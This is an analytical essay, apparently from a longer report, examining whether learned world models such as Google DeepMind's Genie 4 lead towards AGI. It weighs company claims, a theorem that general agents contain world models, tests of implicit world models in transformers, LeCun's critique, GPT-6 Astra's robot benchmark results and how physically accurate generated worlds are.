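LeCun makes the strongest claim for world models, although he dislikes the term AGI. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he argued at a Paris conference in July 2026 that language models are useful but won't lead to real intelligence. He says a four-year-old has learned more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot has learned from all the text online. His company, AMI Labs, reportedly raised $1 billion in its first funding round to build models that learn about the physical world as children and animals do. His position supports Google DeepMind's case less than it may appear to, because he rejects video generators like Genie.

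World Labs and Nvidia have made more practical claims. Observer reported that Nvidia launched a world-model platform in 2025 for training self-driving cars and robots. The Indian Express reported that the chipmaker AMD recently bought World Labs for $8.2 billion, but quoted neither company on AGI. *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*, in The Free Press Journal, mentions Alibaba's world model, Happy Oyster, but doesn't quote Alibaba on AGI either.

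The news reports on Genie 4 cited here don't quote Anthropic, Meta or xAI on whether world models lead to AGI either, so their positions are unknown. Meta has built a world model, V-JEPA 2, but a company can build one for robots without believing that AGI depends on it. Amodei's definition of powerful AI doesn't require a body, which suggests that Anthropic has less need of generated kitchens and warehouses, but he could still think that such a system needs to predict the physical world.

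### How strong the claims are

| Strength | What it means | Who asserts it |
|---|---|---|
| Useful tool | World models help people develop robots, cars, games or films | Nvidia, and OpenAI since it closed Sora |
| Training ground | Agents can learn skills that AGI needs by practising in generated worlds | Google DeepMind, for Genie 2, 3 and 4 |
| Necessary component | Nobody can build AGI without a world model of some kind | LeCun, about human-level intelligence; Google DeepMind, on one reading of the Genie 4 announcement |
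| Sufficient route | Improving world models will lead to AGI without another breakthrough | The Sora team came close in 2024 |

Some statements don't fit neatly in the table. OpenAI's "important milestone" and Altman's bet both presented world models as important to AGI without explaining what they would do for it. "Stepping stone" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to one of several routes to AGI or the only one. Google DeepMind's reason, that agents can train in generated worlds, supports the training-ground claim but doesn't show that world models are necessary for AGI.

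The word "embodied" also narrows some of these claims. The Express Tribune's *Google's Genie 3 brings AI closer to AGI with realistic world-building* (2025) reproduced a post that said Genie 3 could be "the key missing piece for embodied AGI". That might be true even if Genie were no use to an AGI without a body. Parker-Holder and Rivas limited their claim in the same way when they called world models indispensable.

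Brockman's view of text models directly contradicts only part of the table. If GPT models can reach AGI by themselves, a separate world model is not a necessary component, but it could still be a good place to train robots. His view is also compatible with text models containing implicit world models.

### The argument in four premises

None of these announcements sets out a full argument from world models to AGI. The most plausible one has four premises:

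1. An AGI must act well in unfamiliar settings, including physical ones.
2. Acting well in unfamiliar settings requires a world model.
3. Learned simulators can be accurate enough to stand in for reality.
4. Skills that agents learn in these simulators transfer to reality.

If all four are true, practice in learned simulators can give an agent abilities that AGI needs, so better simulators are a step towards AGI.

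**Unfamiliar and physical settings.** Without this premise, an agent could be excellent at gripping tins in an unfamiliar shop and be no closer to AGI. The premise depends mainly on how AGI is defined, so no experiment could refute it. Most definitions require an AGI to cope with unfamiliar tasks, but few clearly require physical action. If AGI only has to work at a computer, developers could simulate office work instead of generating kitchens. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, has founded a company to build simulations of human work in which AI can learn skills, The Decoder reports.

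**The need for a world model.** This premise explains why the experience has to teach prediction and not just reflexes. Subramanian Ramamoorthy, a professor of robot learning at the University of Edinburgh, told Eastern Eye that robots need to anticipate the consequences of different actions to make flexible decisions. If an agent did well in many unfamiliar places, but researchers could find no predictive knowledge in its outputs or its network, that would be strong evidence against his claim. Such evidence would be hard to collect, because the knowledge might be somewhere nobody had looked.

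The meaning of "world model" also changes between this premise and the next. In this one it is knowledge inside the agent, while in the next it is Genie, a separate program. The argument connects the two by assuming that the agent will learn to make its own predictions by practicing in Genie. LeCun could accept that agents need a world model but reject this assumption, since he thinks they can learn one largely by watching the real world. Even if agents don't need an internal world model, Genie might still be useful, because practice can also improve reflexes.

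If the simulator is wrong about something that matters to the task, the agent will learn the wrong lesson. To test this, researchers could record a robot pushing a thousand tins, give the simulator the same starting pictures and the same pushes, and count how many tins fall in each case. If 120 fell in reality and 20 in the simulator, the simulator would be poor for teaching careful stacking, however good its pictures looked. One failure like this wouldn't refute the premise, because the next model might do better. It would be strong evidence against the premise if such errors stopped shrinking as developers added data and computing power. The Sora team was betting that they would keep shrinking.

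**Transfer.** Training in an accurate simulator can still fail to prepare an agent for a real job. The agent might exploit a small flaw in the simulator, or the simulator might not offer the actions the job requires. When Parker-Holder and Fruchter put SIMA, Google DeepMind's agent for 3D virtual worlds, into Genie 3, it could send only navigation commands, so it couldn't have learned to grip a tin there. A good test would give two identical robots the same amount of physical practice and only one of them extra training in generated worlds. If the extra training made no difference in new shops, kitchens and warehouses, the premise would fail.

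The launch announcements suggest that an agent can act in a generated world, but they contain little evidence that it learns anything there that it can use elsewhere. For Genie 2, Parker-Holder and colleagues showed SIMA following instructions to open a red door and a blue one in a generated scene. The Genie 3 demonstration tested whether the worlds were compatible with "future agent training".

The argument also needs all four premises to be true. If each were 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all four were true would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. But they are probably not independent. For example, a more accurate simulator should make transfer more likely, which would raise the figure.

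Even then, the conclusion is only that learned simulators are a step towards AGI. To show that they are a *necessary* step, the argument would need a fifth premise, that agents can't get enough practice in any other way. Hand-written simulators and large fleets of physical robots are two alternatives. Altman suggested a third when he told a16z that language models may go far enough to figure out the next breakthrough themselves. If he is right, AI researchers without bodies might come first and then invent better world models for robots.

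### Whether the claims are marketing

The usual objection is that companies mention AGI to make a product sound more important. VentureBeat called the first Sora demonstration "AI hype on steroids" in 2024, when there was no product to use. TechRadar's *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'* describes the AGI talk around Genie 4 as part of a familiar marketing campaign. It predicts that the most immediate value will come from quick prototypes for game developers.

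Companies have commercial interests in world models. Google offers Genie through its AI Ultra subscription and plans to give some business customers early access to Genie 4. Waymo, Google's sister company, uses Genie to simulate rare traffic events, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road, according to heise online. The Indian Express reports that Amazon is in talks to buy the world-model company Decart and that the carmaker Rivian has bought another simulation company, Third Dimension. A start-up that might be building part of AGI is likely to attract a higher price than one that makes game environments.

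Sceptics of world models have financial interests too. Just after OpenAI cut its video products to concentrate on text models, Brockman declared that text models would reach AGI. On the other side, LeCun's criticism of language models helps AMI Labs raise money. Brockman and LeCun disagree about language models, so at least one of them must be wrong, but if a financial motive were enough to dismiss a claim, we would have to dismiss all of these.

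A company's claim is weak evidence when the company has a good reason to make it whether or not it is true, though that motive doesn't make the claim false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 90% chance Google DeepMind would call Genie a stepping stone to AGI if it were one, and an 80% chance it would do so if it weren't, because the phrase helps to sell subscriptions either way. Someone who thought the claim was 50% likely to be true should then raise that only to about 53% after hearing it.

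Spending is somewhat better evidence than a statement on a product page, because it commits a company's resources. OpenAI kept some researchers on world simulation even when it was short of computing power, which suggests that it saw value in the work. But AMD's $8.2 billion and AMI's $1 billion could pay off through robots, cars and games without any progress towards AGI.

The marketing objection is strongest against the word "AGI". Without that word, Google DeepMind is claiming that agents trained in realistic generated worlds will work better in the physical world. That claim is less exciting, but whatever the company's motives were, researchers can test it by comparing the simulators with reality, and agents trained in them with agents that weren't.

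## Does a general agent need a world model, and must it be built separately?

The second premise of the argument for world models, that acting well in unfamiliar settings requires one, has some mathematical support. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proved that an agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment. Their theorem is about knowledge inside the agent, so it doesn't show that anyone has to build a separate world model like Genie.

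### What the theorem proves

Richens and colleagues assume a simple environment with a finite number of states, where the agent always knows which state it is in. The agent has at least two actions and can eventually get from any state to any other. The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) never change.

A simple goal is to reach certain states or take certain actions, either immediately, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of these simple goals, or a choice between sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a robot must deal with a faulty machine by either carrying out a series of repairs or finding an engineer and reporting the fault. The goal's *depth*, n, is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

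No real agent is perfect, so the theorem requires only a *regret bound*, which limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible one:

P(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent achieves it)

This has to hold for every goal up to depth n. If δ is 0.25 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this one has to succeed at least 60% of the time.

An experimenter can then estimate the transition probabilities by setting the agent different goals and watching what it does, without looking inside its network. The error of the estimate P̂ has a limit:

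|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The limit shrinks as the goals get longer (larger n) and as the agent gets better (smaller δ).

### A door that sticks

Suppose a robot can push or pull a door that is either shut or open. The door sticks when shut, so a push opens it only 70% of the time. A pull always shuts the open door. The robot knows the door well, and an experimenter wants to infer the 70% figure from the robot's choices.

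The experimenter sets the robot a goal that involves pushing the shut door ten times and closing it again whenever it opens. Before these ten pushes, the robot makes a starting move, either a pull or a push. If it starts with a pull, it achieves the goal only if the door then opens at most k times in the ten pushes. If it starts with a push, the door must open more than k times. The starting move is like a bet, and a good agent bets on the likelier outcome.

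| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Best starting move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Push |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Push |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Pull |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Pull |

The robot switches at k = 7, so the experimenter divides 7 by 10 and gets 0.7. The exact match is lucky, since ten pushes can only give estimates that are multiples of 0.1.

The estimate is less precise when the robot is less reliable. With δ = 0.5, the robot may take the worse bet if that bet is at least half as likely to win as the better one. It could therefore switch at 6, 7 or 8, giving an estimate of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21 (the starting move, then a push and its result ten times), for which the theorem guarantees an error of at most about 0.2. Longer goals compensate by lowering this limit, which falls to about 0.02 with 1,000 pushes. Even with δ =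 0.9, when the robot might succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible one, 1,000 pushes would be enough to get within 0.05.

The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. Suppose one push in 1,000 traps someone's fingers. With 1,000 pushes and δ = 0.5, the error could be as large as 0.0014, more than the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard while treating the accident as impossible.

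Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents always failed some goals completely, so they didn't satisfy any useful regret bound. The recovered world models were still accurate on average, and the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. This suggests that the result can hold even when not every assumption does, at least in a toy environment.

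### What the theorem leaves open

Short-sighted agents don't need a world model. If a robot only wants the door to be open at the next step, it should push whether pushing works 70% of the time or 7%, so its choice doesn't reveal how often pushing works. Richens and colleagues prove that even an agent that is perfect at all such goals reveals nothing useful about the transition probabilities. But this exception matters little for AGI, because most jobs take many steps.

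A more serious worry is that the goals in the proof are bets on how often something will happen. An agent has to know the odds to bet well, so assuming that it bets well already assumes much of the conclusion. People rarely need a robot to make a door open at most seven times in ten, and an agent could be good at ordinary jobs but bad at these bets.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, partly answers this by using simpler goals, which are still bets but look more like ordinary tasks. For example, the experimenter could let the robot choose between opening the door on three pushes in a row and failing to open it on one push. The chances are 34% and 30%, so it should choose the three openings. If it had to open the door four times in a row, the chance would be only 24%, so it should choose the single failure. Together,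 these two choices show that the door opens between 68% and 72% of the time.

Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random and can't observe the whole state, as long as δ is below 0.5. This is closer to the situation of a robot with a camera, but the goals still refer to the real state of the world, so the agent may achieve one without detecting it. The result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. For example, an agent whose camera shows the same grey picture in every state could achieve goals about pictures perfectly without learning anything about its surroundings. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly.

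*World Models in Pieces* (2026) raises a different objection. A real agent may do well on some tasks and fail on others, so its knowledge is likely to be fragmented. For example, a web agent might predict every page of an online shop except the checkout. A weak point like this can invalidate a guarantee that covers all goals, even if most tasks never involve the checkout.

The theorem also doesn't specify what form the knowledge takes. Richens and colleagues prove only that the policy contains the information, and don't claim that the agent uses it to plan. A Dreamer agent with a separate predictive network could satisfy the theorem, and so could a language model that never outputs a prediction. Richens and colleagues argue that developers might as well build the model explicitly, since no general agent can avoid learning one. But it seems just as reasonable to conclude that if every capable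 agent learns a world model anyway, developers may not have to build one.

### Testing predictors for world models

The theorem applies only to agents that are already good at long goals, so whether language models learn world models in practice is a separate question. Keyon Vafa of Harvard University and colleagues have tested small models on subjects where researchers know the right answer.

In one test, Vafa's team trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn taxi routes in New York, then had them generate routes between pairs of places that had not appeared together in training. A model with a consistent map should allow the same continuations after any two routes that bring a taxi to the same corner with the same destination. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) reports that a model trained on random drives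 scored 100% when this test covered only the next turn, but 50% when it covered longer continuations. The model could predict legal next turns without having a consistent map of the city.

The same paper found that the training data made a large difference in the board game Othello. One model learned from synthetic games and another from championship games. When the researchers replaced some of the models' moves with other legal ones, the first model continued almost perfectly, while the second failed immediately. A plausible reason is that champions avoid many legal positions, so the second model had rarely seen them. This somewhat supports training agents in many varied worlds, including ones where things go wrong.

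Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tried a harder subject, the motion of planets. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found geometric patterns that predicted where planets would be, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravitation that also applied to other problems. The researchers wanted to know whether a transformer that could predict orbits would get as far as Newton. The experiment had four steps:

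1. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun, using Newton's laws, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions. It did so almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999) in solar systems it had not seen.
2. They trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, giving it 1% of the true forces in our solar system. Its predictions for the rest were poor.
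3. They repeated the force training on 10,000 solar systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best fitted the transformer's answers.
4. They applied the program to five different samples of solar systems, and got a different law each time.

Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. One of the recovered laws was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. When the researchers gave another model the true masses, velocities and relative positions, the same method recovered Newton's law every time.

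They also tested models of Othello. When they trained one to draw the board, it often misplaced pieces but still got the set of legal moves right. It had kept about as much information about the board as its original task required. MuZero's hidden state is similarly limited to what its task requires, and MuZero plays very well. This limitation becomes a problem when the model is given a new task, such as counting the pieces.

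These results are good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee an understanding of the mechanism. They are weaker evidence about frontier models, which are far larger and also learn from text that explains Newton's laws. The network's design also matters. Vafa and colleagues mention a 2023 experiment in which a different kind of network, with Newton's laws of motion built in, recovered the law of gravitation from orbits. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the transformer failed, and notes that 20 billion tokens of training data had not been enough.

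The strongest evidence on the other side comes from systems built after Vafa's team ran these tests. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 and used them to plan, which the taxi model could not have done.

Alibaba's Qwen team has also trained language models to predict what a computer will do next, using more than 10 million recorded interactions. The models cover seven kinds of environment, including command lines, websites and Android phones. In one example, an agent runs a Python script, and the model predicts that the script will run out of memory and writes the resulting error message. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that the system predicted such results significantly better than existing frontier models on a benchmark the team built.

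These results show that language models can learn usable world models, at least of games and software. Astra did so without a separate simulator. Qwen's models needed special training, which suggests that ordinary training leaves gaps, even for computer tasks.

### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun thinks the gaps are too large for more training to fix. In an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, he advised other researchers, "If you are interested in human-level AI, don't work on LLMs" (large language models). He supports this with four claims.

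He first compares how much data a large language model and a young child receive. The model trains on about 3 × 10¹³ tokens (pieces of words) of about three bytes each, or roughly 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the two million fibres of the optic nerves each carry a byte per second, the child has received about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

The two totals are almost equal, and the text would take a person 400,000 years to read, so the comparison mainly shows that people can't learn about the world by reading alone. It also measures bytes instead of useful information, and an hour of looking at the same room contains a lot of repetition. People born blind receive hardly any of this visual data but still learn how objects behave. Language models also no longer learn from text alone.

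LeCun's second claim is that models which generate tokens don't work for continuous, noisy data such as video and sensor readings, and this is why he prefers JEPA. The claim looks too strong now that such models can control simulated robots from camera images, but their control is still slow and often clumsy.

He also claims that agents built on language models go straight from a situation to an action, with "no way to imagine the effect of actions". He wants agents to use a world model to predict the result of each possible action and then search for the best one. This is the weakest part of his case, because Astra already planned with models of its own in the ARC-AGI-3 games. If Richens and colleagues are right, any agent that did well enough on goals that take many steps would have to contain this kind of predictive information, whatever its architecture.

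The fourth claim is about learning new physical tasks. LeCun points out that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours and that any 10-year-old can clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher without training, while AI systems need enormous numbers of examples or massive simulation. This is the best part of his argument, because good results on text and games don't show that AI systems can learn physical tasks as efficiently as people do.

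Even if all four claims were true of today's models, it wouldn't follow that research on language models is a dead end. Developers could add better memory, train the models on more video or connect them to a separate world model. LeCun must also claim that none of these changes would be enough, which is much harder to support.

### Why OpenAI closed its robotics team

OpenAI took the opposite approach in November 2026, when it moved its robotics researchers into its main research team under chief research officer Mark Chen (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*). The people working on hardware and applications now report to Greg Brockman.

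OpenAI told Fortune that its researchers began the year assuming that building on models like Sora was the best way to make progress in robotics, but then found that general models, including GPT-6 Astra, could control robots directly. This is a change from the spring, when OpenAI closed the Sora app and said the team would work on world simulation for robotics.

Guanya Shi of Carnegie Mellon University told Shao he took the move as a sign that OpenAI sees robotics as "no longer a special problem". On this view, a robot is one more thing for a general model to operate, like a spreadsheet or a legal database.

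Money may also have played a part. OpenAI reportedly lost $10.9 billion on its operations in the latest quarter, and a company under that pressure might merge its teams even if the technical case for it were weak. But OpenAI is still developing its own humanoid robot, which Altman wants to show publicly in 2027.

### Language models in control of simulated robots

Nvidia tested Astra on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks with written instructions that test whether a robot can recognise objects, understand how they relate to each other and follow a procedure. According to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026), Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time when it worked in a continuous session of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In a simpler setup, where it controlled the robot directly, it succeeded 66.3% of the time. Nvidia had not trained Astra on any robot data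 for the test.

The best specialised robot model scored 51.0%, but this figure comes from the benchmark's leaderboard, not Nvidia's own runs. The study is probably *Astranomy*, by Yang, Khetan and Zhang of Nvidia. *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How* (2026) cites it as an empirical study of Astra as a robot policy.

Other researchers have found the same pattern with different numbers. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports a separate RoboLab run in which Astra scored 57.1% on a standard budget and 69.2% on ten times that budget. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) used RoboMME, whose tasks require the robot to remember earlier events. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) used RoboDojo, a much harder set of tasks.

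| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Best specialised model listed |
|---|---|---|
| RoboLab, Nvidia's study | 74.8% | 51.0% |
| RoboLab, separate study | 57.1% | 42.9% |
| RoboMME | 92.1% | 60.8% |
| RoboDojo | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Astra's score on RoboMME is about the same as the human reference of 90.5%, although the people used a different interface. It came first on RoboDojo but still failed more than three-quarters of the time. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 succeeded less than 1% of the time on the same benchmark, so progress has been fast.

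These results bear on whether developers have to build a world model separately. Astra has no learned simulator of its own, yet it beat FLUX 3 Action, the best specialised model in the separate RoboLab study. FLUX is a *world action model*, which predicts future observations along with the robot's actions. Prediction may still help specialised models. FLUX scored 42.9%, while π0.5, the best of those that go directly from images and instructions to actions, scored 28.0%. The models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

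Results with a whole humanoid body are more mixed. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, gave nine language models control of a simulated Unitree G1 robot for ten household and industrial tasks. Each model wrote code to direct the robot while a separate controller kept it balanced, according to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. The models had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for themselves. The firm then changed the room layouts and lighting for the scored attempts.

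The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It got full marks on tasks with a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor belt, and all nine models got full marks for navigating a warehouse. Grasping was much harder. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher attempts, the nine models together put only five dishes in the rack, far fewer than the 10-year-old in LeCun's example would.

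In a separate experiment, Artificial Analysis told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine broke it at least once. The models may not have predicted well enough how hard the fingers would press or when the dish would slip.

The language models in the test also relied on the balance controller to keep the robot upright. Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they have to drive a robot's joints, but can complete navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervise a controller that has already been trained. OpenAI's general models therefore still need some specialised parts.

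### Delay, cost and local experience

Astra is too slow for many jobs. In Nvidia's direct version, each decision took 18.56 seconds on average, according to unwire.hk, while specialised models needed only milliseconds. A tin that slips off a one-metre-high shelf hits the floor in less than half a second, long before Astra could decide how to respond.

The Codex version's success rate was 8.5 percentage points higher, but each success used 30.9 million tokens and cost about $36, compared with about $2 in the direct version.

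In Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Zeyu Shen, a PhD student at Princeton, says that Astra can't react well to sudden changes and is far too large to run on board a robot. A robot that depended on it would stop working if the internet connection failed. Faster chips and smaller models should reduce the problems of reaction speed and size, but they may not remove the need for a local model. Shi also thinks robots will still need small, specialised models on their own computers. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich disagrees and thinks one large model could eventually handle both reasoning and movement.

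Russ Tedrake of MIT raises a different problem: AI labs may lack the experience that robotics companies collect in real factories. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, takes this to mean that general datasets can't reproduce what a company learns at a particular site. Tedrake also runs a robotics company, so he has an interest in making this argument, but it is plausible. For example, a general model may correctly predict how most conveyor belts move but not that one particular belt jerks whenever it starts.

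The objection about delay is a reason to put a small, fast policy on the robot, but that policy might not predict anything explicitly. The objection about missing local experience is a better reason to build a simulator. A company could record the belt for a few weeks, train a simulator on the recordings and let the general model practise in it.

### A language model that plans with a simulator

Developers don't have to choose between a language model and a separate world model. They can combine them, as Google DeepMind proposes to do with its hybrid world models. One possible design for clearing a dinner table would work like this:

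1. The language model looks at the table and proposes several plans, such as lifting the plates one at a time or in a stack.
2. A learned simulator predicts what would happen under each plan.
3. The language model compares the predictions and picks a plan, perhaps rejecting the stack because it tips over.
4. A small, fast policy on the robot carries out the first movement. The cycle then repeats with a new camera image.

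This would meet LeCun's demand that an agent predict the results of its actions before acting. It would also keep the language model's general knowledge, which helps the agent understand what "clear the table" includes.

Some evidence supports dividing the work between a general model and a fast policy. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) paired Astra with π0.5 on part of RoboDojo. Astra corrected the robot's target and got the robot into position, and π0.5 then carried out the movement. The pair succeeded 48% of the time and used 625 million tokens over 50 tasks, compared with 1,132 million when Astra controlled the robot alone.

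Dividing the work doesn't always help. On RoboMME, a three-level system that used Astra only as a planner scored 79.1%, 13 points less than Astra scored when it commanded the robot's hand itself. Information lost when the planner handed over to the lower levels could explain the gap, though the systems also differed in other ways.

In both examples, Astra's partner chose or carried out movements, so neither tests whether a learned simulator would improve Astra's plans. Qwen's work comes closer to testing this, though only for software. The team used its language world model in two ways. In one, the model was a separate simulator that replaced thousands of real software environments while another model trained as an agent. Training this way brought larger gains than training in real environments alone, partly because the simulator could produce awkward situations on request, such as a disk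 that fills up during an installation.

In the other, the team first trained a single model to predict what the environment would do, then trained it as an agent. The prediction training improved its results on seven benchmarks. An agent can therefore benefit from learning to predict, even if it has no separate simulator when it acts.

A separate simulator is most likely to be worth building when a mistake would do serious damage and is hard to describe in words or code, as when a wet plate slides through a robot's fingers. But a simulator that predicts the slip incorrectly could be worse than none, because it might show the plate surviving and lead the language model to go ahead. Researchers could test whether the combination helps by giving the same language model the fragile-dish task with and without a simulator, on the same budget, and counting the broken dishes.

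## How closely generated worlds match the real one

A simulator can draw a wet plate perfectly and still be wrong about whether it slips. The third premise of the argument for world models is that learned simulators can be accurate enough to stand in for reality, and nobody can check this just by looking at the pictures. When people call a generated world realistic, they may mean any of four properties:

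- visual realism: the frames look like camera footage
- physical accuracy: objects fall, slide, bounce and break as they would in reality
- correct response to actions: the predicted result fits what the agent did
- consistency over time: things stay the same until something changes them, even while they are out of view

A generated world can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose the supermarket robot is practising with simulated jars of jam. If the jars look like cartoons but topple at the right angle, only the visual realism is poor. If they look real but never topple, the physics is wrong. If a jar lands on the shelf whatever command the robot sends, the simulator isn't responding to the robot's actions. If the jam has turned into honey by the time the robot returns with another crate, the world is inconsistent.

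How the generated world responds to actions matters most for training. If every command puts the jar on the shelf, all policies earn the same reward and the robot can't learn anything. Physical accuracy matters as far as the task depends on it. A robot that only drives along the aisles needs correct walls and distances but doesn't need accurate friction for glass. The world has to stay consistent for about as long as the task lasts. Visual realism matters least, although a policy that works from camera images may fail in a real shop if the jars it trained on looked very different.

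### Genie 4 and Genie 3

Published time limits for Genie 4 differ. The Indian Express reported in October that it can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. In November, Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026) reported that the official model page gave about one minute of continuous use. The figures may measure different things, since a company can end a session before the scene becomes inconsistent, perhaps to save computing power.

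The figures for Genie 3 vary too. At its launch, Parker-Holder and Fruchter wrote that it stayed consistent for a few minutes. In a later talk at a game developers' conference, covered in TechSpot's *Google's Genie 3 AI can generate playable worlds*, Google put the limit at around a minute, after which the scene quickly turned into chaotic graphics. Google has since raised Genie 3's session limit from 60 seconds to three minutes. Genie 4 looks better but doesn't clearly last longer in practice, and Google's *Genie 4 is now available* recommends the older model to people who want longer runs.

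Google DeepMind says that Genie 4 simulates aerodynamics and collisions better than Genie 3, but neither the product page nor the November announcement gives a physics score. Google still lists "intricate physical interactions", long-term scene permanence and camera latency among the problems it is working on. TechRadar noted that objects abruptly change or vanish. According to Google DeepMind, drift gets more noticeable after several complex edits and when the user moves around the scene. This could be a problem for simulating a robot that restocks shelves all night, because the robot has to keep moving.

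Genie 3 also couldn't reliably simulate several agents at once, according to The Decoder, and Google DeepMind describes complex interactions between agents as an unsolved challenge for Genie 4. This weakness affects the use Parker-Holder has in mind, helping robots cope with unpredictable people.

The robot demonstration for Genie 4 is also a weak test of how the model responds to actions. It shows Apollo, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik, playing draughts from a language model's captions. A caption such as "the robot picks up the piece" already states the result of the action. A real robot sends commands to its motors, and its fingers may miss the piece.

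### How errors accumulate

Genie generates each frame from the frames before it, so a mistake in one can affect all the later ones. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) warns that when an agent keeps acting on a world model's predictions, small errors can build up until the agent loses control of its task.

At 24 frames per second, two minutes of video contains 2,880 frames. If each frame has a probability p of breaking the scene, the chance that a run of n frames survives is:

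(1 − p)ⁿ

If one frame in 10,000 breaks the scene, about 75% of two-minute runs stay intact. If one in 1,000 does, only about 6% do. For 75% of runs to stay intact through an eight-hour night shift, the error rate could be no higher than about one frame in 2.4 million.

These error rates are invented, and the formula crudely assumes that every frame carries the same risk, whatever happened earlier. A slightly wrong frame probably makes the next error more likely, so the risk should rise during a run. Risk also varies between scenes. Suppose half of them are empty rooms that never break, and the other half are crowded shops where one frame in 500 breaks. The average is still one in 1,000, but about 50% of two-minute runs now finish without breaking, instead of 6%. A developer who knows only the average error rate therefore can't tell how long a particular scene will last.

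Many errors grow gradually. If a simulator running at 24 frames per second misplaces a jar by one millimetre and the error grows by 1% per frame, the jar is off by about 11 millimetres after ten seconds and 12 centimetres after twenty. No single frame looks wrong, but a robot trained in the simulator would learn to reach for the wrong place.

### Measuring physical accuracy

Researchers can test a video model's physics by training it on a world whose laws are known exactly. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024), Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained models on simple simulated videos of balls that moved at a constant speed, collided or flew through the air, then measured the motion in the videos the models generated.

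The models were accurate for balls whose sizes and speeds fell within the range of the training videos, and they improved with more data. Outside that range, the errors were far larger, and more data and bigger models hardly helped. The models seemed to imitate the most similar training video instead of applying a general law. For example, if the training videos showed only slow and fast balls, a ball that started at a medium speed could drift towards one of the speeds in those videos.

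The results were better for new combinations of familiar objects. When the researchers raised the number of scene types in the training data from 6 to 60, the share of videos with abnormal physics fell from 67% to 10%. This suggests that a simulator needs very varied recordings, including accidents. But the models were small and the videos simple, so the experiment is weak evidence about the best current systems.

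For the Physics-IQ benchmark, introduced in 2025, Saman Motamed and colleagues filmed real experiments, each one twice, then gave video models the beginning and compared their continuations with what really happened. A score of 100% meant that the generated video was as close to the first recording as the second recording was. The best model scored less than a third of that. Sora's clips were the hardest for an AI judge to tell from real footage, but Sora had one of the lowest physics scores, so a model can make realistic-looking video without getting the physics right.

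Comparing a generated video with a recording can be unfair because the two can differ and both be physically correct. For example, a dropped coin may land on heads in the recording and on tails in the video. *WorldPhy* (2026), a robotics benchmark, makes this objection and adds that a video can closely resemble the recording but get the contact between two objects wrong. This error is serious for a robot because whether a jar falls depends on how a finger touches it, which may be visible in only a few pixels.

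Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, measured whether generated videos obey physical laws, without using recordings. They gave eight video models an opening picture and a description for each of 40 experiments, then measured quantities that don't depend on the picture's scale. For example, the distance an object falls from rest is proportional to the square of the time, so a ball that has fallen 10 pixels after 5 frames should have fallen 40 pixels after 10 frames, whatever a pixel represents in metres. A ball thrown at 45 degrees should rise to a quarter of the distance it travels before returning to its starting height.

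Most of the measurements turn an error e into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + |e| / a)

The constant a sets how strict the test is. In a test of how a pendulum's length affects its swing, a is 0.2, so an error of 20% gets half the points. Physics makes up 85% of a video's overall score, and a language model's rating of whether the objects stay visible and identifiable makes up the other 15%. If that rating is below 80 out of 100, the video gets no points for physics.

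ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 came first with 57.8 out of 100, followed by MiniMax H3 with 54.9 and Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Super with 42.5. The weakest model scored 18.8. The results varied much more between experiments:

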